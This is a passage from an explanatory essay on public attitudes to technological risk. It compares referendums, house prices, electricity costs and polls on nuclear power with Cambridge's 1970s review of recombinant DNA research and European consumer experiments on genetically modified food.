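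Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's minds. They asked half of a sample of 1,000 Americans to think first about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, to highlight the far greater scale of extinction. This lowered the median chance that people required from 20 to 9.5 per cent, so the comparison partly overcame their insensitivity to scale. But when these people divided resources between preventing extinction and five current problems, their answers were nearly the same as the other half's. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences did not raise the priority people gave to preventing extinction either. It mainly lowered their median estimate of the risk, from 12 to 5 per cent.

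## Nuclear power: referendums, house prices and electricity bills

Decisions about nuclear power require people to give something up, unlike ranking human extinction against other problems in a survey. Reactors supply electricity every day but carry a small chance of spreading radiation over a large area. Since the 1970s, voters in several countries have decided whether to build, start or close them. House prices, electricity bills and decades of polls provide further evidence of how people weigh the benefits against the risk.

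Three accidents shaped these decisions. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, but little radiation escaped. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and a group of United Nations agencies later estimated that radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. Some estimates for Europe as a whole are several times higher. In March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. The Japanese government has attributed one death there to radiation and more than 2,300 deaths in the prefecture to the evacuation and other hardships that followed.

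### What voters decided

| Vote | Time since the last major accident | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, June 1976 | None yet | Strict conditions on new and working reactors | 32.5% in favour |
| Austria, November 1978 | None yet | Starting a finished reactor | 49.5% in favour |
| Sweden, March 1980 | 1 year | How fast to give up nuclear power | 58% for running up to 12 reactors first, 38.7% for closing all within ten years |
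| Italy, November 1987 | 18 months | Repealing three laws that helped nuclear power | 72 to 81% in favour |
| Switzerland, September 1990 | 4 years | A ten-year freeze on new plants | 54.5% in favour |
| Switzerland, September 1990 | 4 years | Phasing out nuclear power | 47.1% in favour |
| Italy, June 2011 | 3 months | Repealing plans for new plants | 94% in favour |
| Switzerland, November 2016 | Nearly 6 years | Closing all working reactors by 2029 | 45.8% in favour |
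| Switzerland, May 2017 | 6 years | An energy law that banned new plants | 58.2% in favour |
| Taiwan, November 2018 | Nearly 8 years | Repealing a 2025 deadline for closing all reactors | 59.5% in favour |
| Taiwan, December 2021 | Nearly 11 years | Finishing a half-built plant | 47.2% in favour |
| Taiwan, August 2025 | 14 years | Reopening a plant that had just closed | 74.2% in favour, but too few votes to pass |

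The two Italian votes came soonest after a serious release of radiation and went most heavily against nuclear power. DW's *Swiss reject quick nuclear exit* reports that Italians voted strongly against the planned new plants in 2011. But the 94 per cent vote overstates the opposition, because the result counted only if more than half of the electorate took part, which gave supporters of nuclear power good reason to stay at home. Three unrelated questions on the same ballot, about water and the prime minister's legal privileges, got almost the same share. Even so, with turnout near 55 per cent, about half of the whole electorate voted against the plants.

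Taiwan's 2025 result has the same weakness in the other direction. The proposal to reopen the plant needed the support of a quarter of all registered voters, and turnout was below 30 per cent. The proposal failed because the 4.3 million people who voted for it were only 22 per cent of the electorate.

Voters did not need an accident to reject nuclear power. Four months before the accident at Three Mile Island, Austrians voted against starting the finished reactor at Zwentendorf, by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. The margin was too small to tell whether fear of radiation or dislike of Kreisky decided the result.

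### New plants and working ones

Voters have been more willing to refuse new nuclear plants than to close working ones. Switzerland offers the best comparison, because the same people voted on both questions on the same day in September 1990. They approved a freeze on construction and rejected a phase-out, with support for the freeze about seven percentage points higher.

Swiss voters did much the same a generation later. According to the Swiss government's *Popular Initiative “For an orderly withdrawal from the nuclear energy programme”*, the country's five reactors produced about 40 per cent of its electricity and were allowed to run for as long as they were safe. Dalton (2016), in *Switzerland Rejects Plans To Speed Up Country’s Nuclear Phaseout*, reported that the Green Party's initiative would have closed three of them in 2017, one in 2024 and the last in 2029. It was rejected by 54.2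 per cent of voters, according to IFES's election database. Six months later, 58.2 per cent voted for a law that banned new plants and funded renewable energy. The two votes are consistent, because the 2017 law left the working reactors alone, although JURIST's *Switzerland voters back renewable energy plan* (2017) presented the second as overturning the first. Some of the law's supporters may also have cared more about subsidies for solar panels than about reactors.

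Lithuania's votes show a larger contrast. In 2008, 91 per cent of those who voted wanted to keep the Ignalina plant open, although its reactors were of the same general design as Chernobyl's and Lithuania had promised the European Union to close them. Turnout fell just short of the required half. Four years later, after Fukushima, almost two-thirds voted against building a modern replacement. If fear of an accident alone had decided these votes, people would probably have chosen to close the old reactors and accept the new one.

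California's Proposition 15 of 1976 threatened working nuclear plants as well as new ones. Under the measure, according to the official summary, *Nuclear Power Plants*, existing reactors would be limited to 60 per cent of their licensed power one year after passage unless the limits on their owners' liability for an accident were lifted. After five years, they would have to cut output by a further 10 per cent annually unless two-thirds of the legislature confirmed that their safety systems and waste storage worked. An analysis by Pacific Gas and Electric, *California's Proposition 15*, attributes the measure's defeat to a campaign about higher costs and lost jobs, and to a feeling that it was too drastic. The company owned reactors and opposed the measure, so it had an interest in this explanation. *Voter attitudes on the 1976 California nuclear initiative* reports that Sacramento County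 voted 60 to 40 against, a closer result than in the state as a whole. That same year, the legislature barred new reactors until there was a way to dispose of their waste, but let the working ones stay open.

In 1989, 53 per cent of Sacramento's voters chose to close Rancho Seco, a working reactor owned by the local utility. The plant had a long record of breakdowns and had pushed up their electricity bills, so they gave up less by closing it than they would have by closing a reliable plant.

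One explanation for the pattern is the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay, since closing a working reactor takes away something people already have. But people who simply weighed cost against risk might vote the same way. Most of the cost of nuclear electricity is the cost of building the plant, so a working reactor offers cheap power in return for its risk, while a new one offers expensive power. The votes fit either explanation, although Zwentendorf is harder to explain by cost, because Austrians had already paid for the plant when they rejected it. They had never used its electricity, however, so rejecting it didn't take away anything they were used to having.

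### House prices near reactors

A referendum counts every vote equally, but people who live near a reactor would suffer most from an accident. If an accident abroad makes buyers more afraid of reactors, houses near a reactor should lose value compared with similar houses farther away.

Early studies found no lasting fall in house prices around Three Mile Island. After Fukushima, Alexander Fink and Thomas Stratmann (2015) found no sign that house prices near American nuclear plants fell compared with prices elsewhere. Shinsuke Tanaka and Jeffrey Zabel (2018) did find a fall close to the plants, but it lasted only about a year. These findings may be compatible, since a brief fall in the price of the nearest houses could fail to show up in an average over a wider area. Any effect was much shorter than the nine years for which a flood raised demand for flood insurance, though the flood had hit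 the town where people bought the insurance, while the Fukushima accident happened in another country.

In Germany, the main effect of Fukushima on house prices near nuclear plants probably had little to do with radiation. After the accident, the government ordered eight reactors to shut at once and later set closing dates for the other nine. Thomas Bauer, Sebastian Braun and Michael Kvasnicka (2017) compared asking prices before and after Fukushima. Prices fell by about 5 per cent near plants that had been running before the accident, and by about 10 per cent near those that shut immediately.

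Houses near the closed reactors lost more value than those near reactors that stayed open, and the economists concluded that job losses were the main cause. A nuclear plant employs hundreds of people, many of whom buy or rent homes nearby. If fear of a meltdown had been the main cause, houses near the closed reactors should have held their value better, because a closed reactor is less dangerous than a running one, even with spent fuel still on the site. The smaller fall near the plants that stayed open also reflects more than fear, because residents knew that those jobs would go too. The loss of a town's largest employer also lasts after the fear has faded, which may happen within a year.

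House prices near a reactor also don't reflect the views of the people most afraid of reactors, who mostly live elsewhere. These prices may therefore be a poor guide to how voters far away feel about the plant.

### What Germany gave up

Germany's reactors supplied about a quarter of its electricity before the Fukushima accident in 2011. A centre-left government had planned to phase them out. Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures, then reversed that decision after the accident. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, her successor, Olaf Scholz, kept the last three reactors running until mid-April 2023, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*.

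*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates what the closures cost by simulating electricity production with the closures and with the reactors still open. It uses a machine-learning model, trained on data from German power plants for 2010 to 2019, to predict how much electricity each plant produces in each hour, given demand, fuel prices, the supply of wind and solar power, and the limits of the grid. The difference between the two simulations is the estimated effect of the policy.

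Coal plants and imports replaced most of the nuclear electricity Germany lost, and wholesale prices rose. The estimated cost to society is €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the study behind this estimate put the deaths at 1,100 a year, according to Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*.

Spread over 83 million people, this comes to between about €36 and €96 each per year. Nobody offered Germans the phase-out at that price, so the figure doesn't measure their willingness to pay to avoid a nuclear accident, even though 81 per cent supported the policy in a 2015 survey cited by Deschenes (2022) in *Out of phase*. Most of the cost was earlier deaths from heart and lung disease, which no one could trace to a particular power station. The part that reached electricity bills was also hard to see, because taxes and surcharges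 made up more than half of what households paid.

Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the exit worthwhile. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) and have had two very large releases of radiation, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one per 10,000 reactor-years. About ten German reactors had closed by the end of the period studied.

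| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a large release from ten reactors | 10 ÷ 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Accident cost that would justify the low estimate | €3 billion × 1,000 | €3 trillion |
| Accident cost that would justify the high estimate | €8 billion × 1,000 | €8 trillion |

Germany's economy produced about €3.5 trillion in 2019. Official estimates of the cost of Fukushima, including compensation and cleanup, are below €200 billion, so a German accident would have to be at least 15 times as expensive.

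However, two accidents are too few to estimate a rate reliably. If the true chance were ten times higher, the break-even cost would be €300 to €800 billion, which is conceivable for an accident near Hamburg or Frankfurt. People who are averse to catastrophe would also pay more than the expected loss to avoid one. The exit looks like a bad bargain at the historical rate, but the calculation can't show whether Germans who distrust that rate are wrong.

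### Replies from defenders of the exit

Defenders of Germany's nuclear phase-out point out that the country's coal use also fell between 2010 and 2020. Over that decade, yearly nuclear output fell by 76 terawatt-hours (TWh) while output from renewables rose by 150 TWh, according to Agora Energiewende (2021), a German think tank. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) therefore call it misleading to say that the phase-out increased the use of coal. The last three plants to close produced just under 30 TWh in their final year, and renewables added more than that in the next, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's nuclear exit one year after*.

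This does not refute the estimate, because the economists' model already included the growth of renewables. About half of Agora's 150 TWh replaced lost nuclear power, and the rest could displace fossil fuels. If the reactors had stayed open, all of it could have displaced fossil fuels. According to Grist, the team found that Germany would then have burned a third less coal and a quarter less gas for electricity.

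A better reply is that renewables would not have grown so fast without the phase-out. Toke, in *German coal use crashes whilst renewables*, argues that opposition to nuclear power inspired much of Germany's renewable energy programme and kept it going. If he is right, Germany without that opposition might have built fewer wind farms and burned almost as much coal. Deschenes says that the results hold even after allowing for the extra renewables built because of the closures. That addresses the years after 2011, but data on power stations cannot show what Germany would have built if the anti-nuclear movement had never existed. So the reply is stronger against the claim that the whole movement did harm than against the claim that Merkel should have closed coal plants first.

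Others think the economists asked the wrong question. Mark Delucchi, a researcher at Berkeley, told Grist that everyone already knew coal was probably worse than nuclear power, and that the important question is how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. Kendziorski, Kemfert and colleagues at the German Institute for Economic Research expected emissions to rise when Germany's last six reactors closed, but still supported closing them (*Nuclear turn*, 2021). They argued that the country needed a definite end to nuclear power before it could agree on where to bury the waste. The economists' cost estimate does not count this as a benefit.

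Critics of Germany's nuclear exit have sometimes overstated its cost. Jan Emblemsvåg claimed in 2024 that the country would have saved about €600 billion by keeping its reactors instead of expanding renewables. Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues showed in *Critical response to the scientific article* that he had counted some costs twice. He added the €387 billion that owners of wind and solar plants spent to the €309 billion in subsidies that helped them pay for it.

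Estimates of deaths vary widely too. A 2025 analysis of hourly generation data, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, attributes 5,800 avoidable deaths to the closures. Brussels Signal's *Former German finance minister claims nuclear phase-out has not harmed the country* (2026) cites an Anthropocene Institute estimate of 19,200 over a decade, and *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, puts the total at 24,000. The estimates cover different periods and depend heavily on assumptions about how much coal the reactors would have displaced. Even the lowest is more than twice the official count of deaths from Fukushima.

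There is also a dispute over gas. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff wrote in The Nation in 2022 that the closures had deepened Germany's dependence on Russia. According to Komanoff's reply to him, Paul Hockenos, a writer in Berlin, blamed the government for buying more Russian gas and expanding clean energy too slowly. Both can be true, since a country short of electricity can make up the difference in several ways.

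### Cold weather in Japan

Japan shut all its reactors for inspection after Fukushima, and most stayed shut for years. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead and raised electricity prices, by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they had turned the heating down.

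In the 2019 version of their paper, they estimated that higher electricity prices caused at least 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, home to 28 per cent of Japan's population. They compared this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima. The official count of deaths from the evacuation and its aftermath has since risen past 2,300, but the price effect for the whole country would also be larger. Their estimate also leaves out deaths from the air pollution caused by burning more fossil fuels.

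The comparison does not settle whether Japan was right to close the reactors. Closing them could prevent deaths only from future accidents, and nobody can count how many it prevented to weigh them against the deaths from higher prices. In 2011 Japan had just learned that its regulators had misjudged the danger from tsunamis, so it had more reason than Germany to suspect that its other plants were less safe than it had believed. That makes a few months of inspections easy to defend, but keeping the reactors closed became harder to justify with each further year without an accident elsewhere.

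Neither country's public reacted to the deaths from coal or cold as it did to Fukushima. The Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) suggests that people accept risks more easily when the deaths are dispersed, as on the roads. If this means that people mind 100 deaths more when they happen together, the experiments on mass accidents give it little support. Deschenes argues more convincingly that people can see a nuclear accident and know what caused it. They can't tell which deaths from stroke would have been avoided if a reactor had stayed open.

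### Opinion after 2022

Germans changed their minds when energy became scarce. In August 2022, with the reactors due to close at the end of the year, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that only 15 per cent wanted to keep to that date, while 41 per cent wanted the reactors to run for a few more months and 41 per cent wanted to keep using nuclear power in the longer term. When the last reactors shut in April 2023, 59 per cent thought the decision to close them was wrong. In a 2025 survey for the price-comparison site Verivox, 55 per cent supported a return to nuclear power.

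Germany did not restart its reactors. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in 2025, called the exit a serious strategic mistake in January 2026, but by then the owners had spent years dismantling the plants. That April, a former finance minister was still arguing that the exit had done the country no harm, Brussels Signal reported. Keeping a reactor open for another winter had cost little, but once the reactors were gone, returning to nuclear power meant paying for new ones. People can tell a pollster they favour nuclear power without having to pay for it.

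In Japan, the Asahi newspaper found in February 2023 that 51 per cent supported restarting reactors and 42 per cent opposed it, the first majority in favour in its polls since the Fukushima accident. Two years later the government dropped its goal of relying on nuclear power as little as possible. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric, the company that ran the Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. Local people were less willing than the national figures suggest. In a survey by the prefecture before the restart, 60 per cent of residents said the conditions for restarting had not been met, and nearly 70 per cent were worried about Tokyo Electric running the plant. Much of the electricity goes to Tokyo, so local residents bear the risk while other people get most of the benefit.

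American support for nuclear power also grew. The Pew Research Center found that 43 per cent of Americans favoured more nuclear plants in 2020 and 59 per cent did in 2025. Gallup recorded a low of 44 per cent support for nuclear energy in 2016 and 61 per cent in 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to help quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. The owner of Three Mile Island plans to restart the reactor next to the one that melted down and sell its output to Microsoft for data centres.

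Higher energy prices cannot explain all of this. Support in Pew's polls had already reached 50 per cent in 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine. Concern about the climate and foreign suppliers, and a decade without another accident, would also raise support. The German figures are the best evidence that price mattered, because opinion shifted within months without any new information about reactor safety. In the rating surveys, people still dreaded nuclear power after decades of familiarity with it, so many of the new supporters may still fear reactors but have decided that they need the electricity.

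### Did fear or cost stop nuclear power?

Public opinion may have mattered less to the industry's fate than this evidence suggests. Construction costs are a rival explanation, and the timing in the United States favours it. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, and every reactor they had ordered from 1975 onward was later cancelled. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and interest rates were high.

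Cost remained a problem even where the public supported nuclear power. Georgia's two new reactors at Vogtle started up in 2023 and 2024, seven years late, and cost about $35 billion against an original estimate of $14 billion. South Carolina's utilities abandoned a similar pair in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Swiss government told voters before the 2017 referendum that stricter safety standards had made new plants uneconomic, and mentioned the subsidies for Britain's £18 billion Hinkley Point C. If the government was right, the Swiss gave up very little by banning new plants. Mühleberg, one of the reactors they had declined to close in 2016, shut three years later because its owner no longer thought it worth the money.

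However, fear can make reactors expensive. Frightened voters elect politicians who demand more safety equipment, and lawsuits delay construction while interest accumulates. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) estimated that more than half of the increase in American reactor costs from 1976 to 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers, and that safety rules accounted for only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. Some of that supervision was a response to changing rules, so these causes are not fully separate, but a good deal of the expense still looks like ordinary bad management.

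The closures reflect what voters and politicians thought of the risk, and some party politics, more than cost. Austria had already spent the equivalent of about €1.4 billion on Zwentendorf when it decided not to switch the plant on, and Germany shut reactors that could have produced electricity for years longer. The lack of new plants in countries that never banned them is much weaker evidence of public fear, since investors would have had reason to stay away even without it.

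## Genetic engineering: a city's decision on laboratory research and shoppers' choices

Genetic engineering means altering an organism's DNA directly instead of by selective breeding. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and called the result recombinant DNA. They usually grew it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some of them worried that an altered strain could escape and spread disease. The danger had most of the qualities that made people dread nuclear power. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that in 1976 a residents' group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote that a nuclear accident would at least kill people quickly.

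Cambridge now has one of the world's densest clusters of biotechnology companies. Genetically modified (GM) food has been much less successful in Europe, although many Europeans will buy it when it is available.

### The scientists' pause

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked other biologists to put off some experiments until they knew more about the hazards. Researchers had already put DNA from frogs and fruit flies into bacteria. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the pause covered experiments that gave bacteria resistance genes their species did not already have, and experiments that joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. For most other animal DNA, Berg and colleagues only advised scientists not to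 go ahead lightly.

Many scientists protested the pause, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Compliance was probably easier because few laboratories could do the work and nobody yet had a product to sell.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The historian Robin Scheffler (2025) explains in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that they discussed how genetic engineering research should proceed more than whether it should. The participants recommended matching the precautions to the hazard. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, turned this into rules in June 1976.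 The rules ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4, and required riskier experiments to use weakened microbes that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. According to the NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, the rules were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. However, they bound only researchers the NIH funded.

### A review board of residents

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and several of its biologists objected. The mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting the university for years, read about the dispute in a local newspaper and called public hearings. He asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country, while Harvard's scientists spoke of a possible cure for cancer. One protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's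 *From recombinant DNA to AI*.

In July the city council voted five to four to halt the work for three months, and it later extended the halt by another three. Scheffler says the halt covered all recombinant DNA work in the city, but *Current Opinion*, a 1976 account, reports that it covered only experiments that needed a P3 or P4 laboratory. That account came from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had campaigned on the issue.

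The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a review board. In the City of Cambridge's letter of appointment (1976), Sullivan explained that he had rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of biologists because the disagreement was among biologists, and he doubted he could find any without a settled view.

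He chose nine residents instead. They were the city's health commissioner, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a businessman who had once been mayor, a former councillor, a nun who worked for a hospital's board of directors, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, who studied environmental policy at Tufts University. None did research in biology, but three worked in medicine or public health. Krimsky was already familiar with the dispute because he was close to Science for the People.

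Sullivan gave the board two months, Cramer reported in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*. According to Cambridge Day, the board took more than four months, meeting twice a week and hearing both sides as a jury would. Its members listened to at least 35 people over 75 hours and deliberated for another 25. They unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

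The council put almost all of their proposals into law on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH rules binding on everyone in the city, whoever paid for the research, and added several of its own:

- Laboratories had to write a safety manual and train all their staff.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include someone from the community with no ties to the institution.
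- Experiments in P3 laboratories had to use specially weakened bacteria.
- Laboratories had to test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to detect whether any had colonised the workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses.
- A new city committee would inspect laboratories, and the health commissioner could close one that broke the rules. The fine was $200 a day.

The ordinance also banned any experiment that needed stronger containment than this. Vellucci had told reporters that he wanted "a 100 per cent guarantee" of safety. Joseph Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci first proposed banning the research altogether. When that failed, he joined the other eight councillors in voting for the ordinance, but filed an affidavit stating that he still opposed the work.

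The board had no such guarantee either, but after about a hundred hours of work it accepted a small, uncertain risk to its own city in return for knowledge that would mostly benefit people elsewhere. The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, and his colleague Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board. Their praise is good evidence that laypeople can learn enough to judge a technical risk, but it doesn't show that any nine citizens would have reached the same verdict. An official picked the members, and Cambridge Day's account suggests that the scientists who favoured the research argued more skilfully than those who opposed it.

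The Cambridge board could also choose a middle course, allowing the research but adding the precautions worried residents wanted. Austrians who distrusted the Zwentendorf reactor could only vote for or against starting it. The board's report helped the city council, which had split five to four over stopping the work, agree unanimously on how to continue it.

A former member of the board who had agreed to university research under strict rules later opposed a company laboratory. When Biogen applied to open one in East Cambridge in 1980, she spoke against it as "Mrs. Average Citizen". She told the hearing that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened" because industry was once again coming to people who knew nothing about its plans.

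### Why the fear faded

Two years later Biogen asked to build a pilot plant that would grow bacteria in volumes 100 times the city's limit, and no residents came to the hearing to object. A few weeks after that, a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. Biogen's president had to take water samples from the sewers and answer to city officials, but the plant opened the following year.

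Scheffler attributes the change to time, experience and money. Cambridge had been losing factories for decades, and in 1980 Massachusetts voters limited property taxes, so the city badly needed new businesses to tax. Vellucci had voted against Biogen's first laboratory. By 1982, according to the head of another company, the Genetics Institute, Vellucci was privately promising to "roast" that company at its public hearing while assuring its head that he wanted it in Cambridge. *From Controversy to Cure* recounts that at the opening of Biogen's plant he declared that he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes". In 1976 the city had asked residents to bear a risk for the sake of science, but now they were getting jobs and revenue in return.

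The passing of time cannot be the whole explanation, because people in neighbouring cities had lived through the same quiet years and were still afraid. Early in 1981 the Genetics Institute tried to open a laboratory in Somerville, next to Cambridge. Its founder offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. Two hundred residents came to a meeting, where an alderman asked how they were supposed to feel about something that had frightened scientists five years earlier. The company gave up on Somerville, met more protests in Boston, and then moved to Cambridge. A Biogen executive had already written that Cambridge's rules were stricter than those elsewhere, but that there "the battle has been fought". About ninety communities in the region had adopted their own rules by 2024, often with the industry's encouragement.

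A few years without an accident are weak evidence that a rare catastrophe won't happen, so the residents' growing confidence was weaker evidence of safety than it may have seemed. Biologists had better evidence from experiments in the late 1970s, which showed that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut and that bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules as these results came in. Scientists could safely try to cause some of the feared events in a sealed room, which they could not do with a reactor meltdown.

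By 2023 people in Cambridge were complaining about laboratories' noise, light and parking, according to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023). The department credits the public's part in oversight, but it runs that oversight and so has reason to judge it favourably. Fear persists elsewhere and about more dangerous work. Boston University proposed a high-security laboratory in 2003, and neighbours delayed it by several years. In 2022 some opponents of new laboratories in Revere, a city near Boston, brought up the theory that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory.

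### What French shoppers would pay

GM soya and maize reached European ports in 1996. Most of the first GM crops resisted weedkiller or insects, which helped farmers, but shoppers could see no difference. Ruffieux, in *Consumers behaviours when confronted with GMOs in food*, reports that 89 per cent of the French opposed GM ingredients in their food.

Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2004), in *Do Consumers Really Refuse To Buy Genetically Modified Food?*, tested whether people would act on this by having a demographically representative group of French consumers bid their own money for foods that differed only in GM content. Each participant wrote down the most they would pay for a product, and the experimenters drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid at least that much bought the product at the price drawn.

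Under this procedure, shoppers do best by bidding what the product is worth to them. Suppose a packet of biscuits is worth €1.50 to someone. If she bids €2, she may have to buy it for €1.80. If she bids €1 and the price is €1.20, she misses a purchase she would have wanted. Comparing her bids for the GM and the conventional product then shows how much the difference matters to her.

| Response to the GM product | Share of participants |
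|---|---|
| Would not buy it | 35% |
| Would buy it if it was cheap enough | 42% |
| Indifferent, or preferred it | 23% |

Almost two-thirds would therefore buy GM food at some price, in a country where 89 per cent of people opposed it in a poll. Someone who wants a discount before buying GM biscuits thinks they are worse than ordinary ones, and would probably tell a pollster so. Adding these people to those who refused outright gives 77 per cent who preferred food without GM ingredients, which is fairly close to the poll result. The poll was roughly right about which product people preferred, but it could not show that more than half of those 77 per cent would buy GM food at a discount.

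*Genetically Modified Organisms in the Food Supply*, a working paper by the same economists, compared bids with survey answers. The participants in both the bidding and the survey were demographically representative, so an unusual sample does not explain the gap either.

The team also tested whether shoppers notice GM ingredients on food labels, and Just Food reported that most did not. Ordinary sales figures may therefore overstate acceptance, since some people buy foods they would refuse if they read the label. The participants in the table's three groups, however, knew what they were bidding on.

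### Fruit stalls and a bread stand

Researchers from the University of Otago in New Zealand studied shoppers' choices by setting up roadside fruit stalls in New Zealand, Sweden, Belgium, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. *Acceptance of GM Food* (2007), a summary by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotech crops, describes the design. The stalls offered fruit labelled "organic", "conventional" or "spray-free genetically modified", and the researchers varied the prices. All of it was the same conventional fruit, so taste and appearance could not affect the choice.

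Many more people bought the fruit labelled as GM than surveys had led the researchers to expect, according to The Fish Site's *Consumers More Likely to Choose GM if Benefits Clear*. In Scitizen's *GM Food With Consumer Benefits Proves Popular Choice*, the team concluded that Europeans would accept GM food if it offered them a clear benefit. But their label promised two things at once, so someone who disliked genetic modification but disliked pesticides more would have chosen the GM fruit. So would someone who simply took the cheapest. The sales don't show how well fruit labelled only as GM would have sold, which is closer to what the first GM crops offered.

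Switzerland allowed a more direct comparison between votes and purchases. In 2005, 55.7 per cent of Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing GM crops, which parliament has since extended several times. For *How Would Swiss Consumers Decide if They Had Freedom of Choice?*, Aerni, Scholderer and Ermen (2011) then sold bread at five places in the country, labelled as containing organic, conventional or GM maize. They gave buyers a questionnaire asking how they had voted. Price and setting influenced what people bought in ways their general political attitudes did not predict. Offering GM bread also raised total sales, although Swiss retailers had assumed it would put customers off.

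### What a purchase leaves out

These results don't prove that the Swiss or the French approved of GM crops. People choosing a loaf are deciding only about that loaf, but as citizens they may also be thinking about wildlife, the companies that own the seeds, or harm that nobody could undo once the plants had spread. A discount on the loaf does not compensate them for these concerns. Noussair told Just Food that opinion surveys reach people as voters, not as consumers. His results are therefore good evidence about the market for GM biscuits but weak evidence about how the French would vote on GM farming.

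The setting could bias the results in either direction. People who have agreed to spend an afternoon bidding on food may feel they ought to buy some. But they also know researchers are watching them, which might make them act on principles they would forget in a supermarket.

Shoppers also make these choices in a regulated market. Ruffieux notes that no GM food could be sold in France until it had passed an official assessment of its risks to health and the environment. Participants might therefore reasonably have assumed that the biscuits were safe. Their willingness to buy an approved product does not show whether they would accept one sold without approval. Similarly, people in Cambridge accepted the research together with the rules.

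### Why the restrictions lasted

The European Union stopped approving new GM crops in 1998. According to Marks, Kalaitzandonakes and Vickner, consumers' worries owed much of their influence to heavy media coverage and activism. Approvals resumed in 2004 under new rules. Food must now carry a label if GM material makes up more than 0.9 per cent of an ingredient, or if its presence is not accidental. Since 2015 member states have also been able to ban the growing of GM crops, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory.

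Shoppers who would have bought GM food seldom could, because most supermarkets had removed it by then. Supermarkets might do this even if most customers were willing to buy it. Suppose a manufacturer sells biscuits to 100 people and earns 20 cents a packet, or €20 in all. GM maize would save it 2 cents a packet. If 35 customers stopped buying, as the French bids suggest, the manufacturer would earn 22 cents from each of the other 65, or €14.30. That is less than before, even without giving a discount to the customers who want one. A minority who refuse GM food can therefore determine what everyone is sold, provided that avoiding the ingredient costs little.

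Shops could sell both GM and conventional food, and Noussair and colleagues calculated that consumers would gain if they did. But keeping the two kinds of crop apart from field to shelf costs money, and a chain that stocked GM food risked protests. Once shops stopped selling it, nobody could find out whether customers would have avoided it, and politicians could take its absence as proof of public opposition. Meanwhile, meat and milk from animals fed imported GM soya need no GM label, and Europeans went on consuming them.

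Shoppers also had little reason to complain when the first GM foods disappeared. In a review for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, Rowe and Watermeyer conclude that perceived benefit is consistently among the strongest influences on whether people accept GM food, and that the early products mainly helped producers. Someone who sees no benefit in a product has no reason to accept even a tiny risk from it. Germans who changed their minds about nuclear reactors in 2022 were worried about losing electricity, but Europeans have not gone short of food for lack of GM maize.

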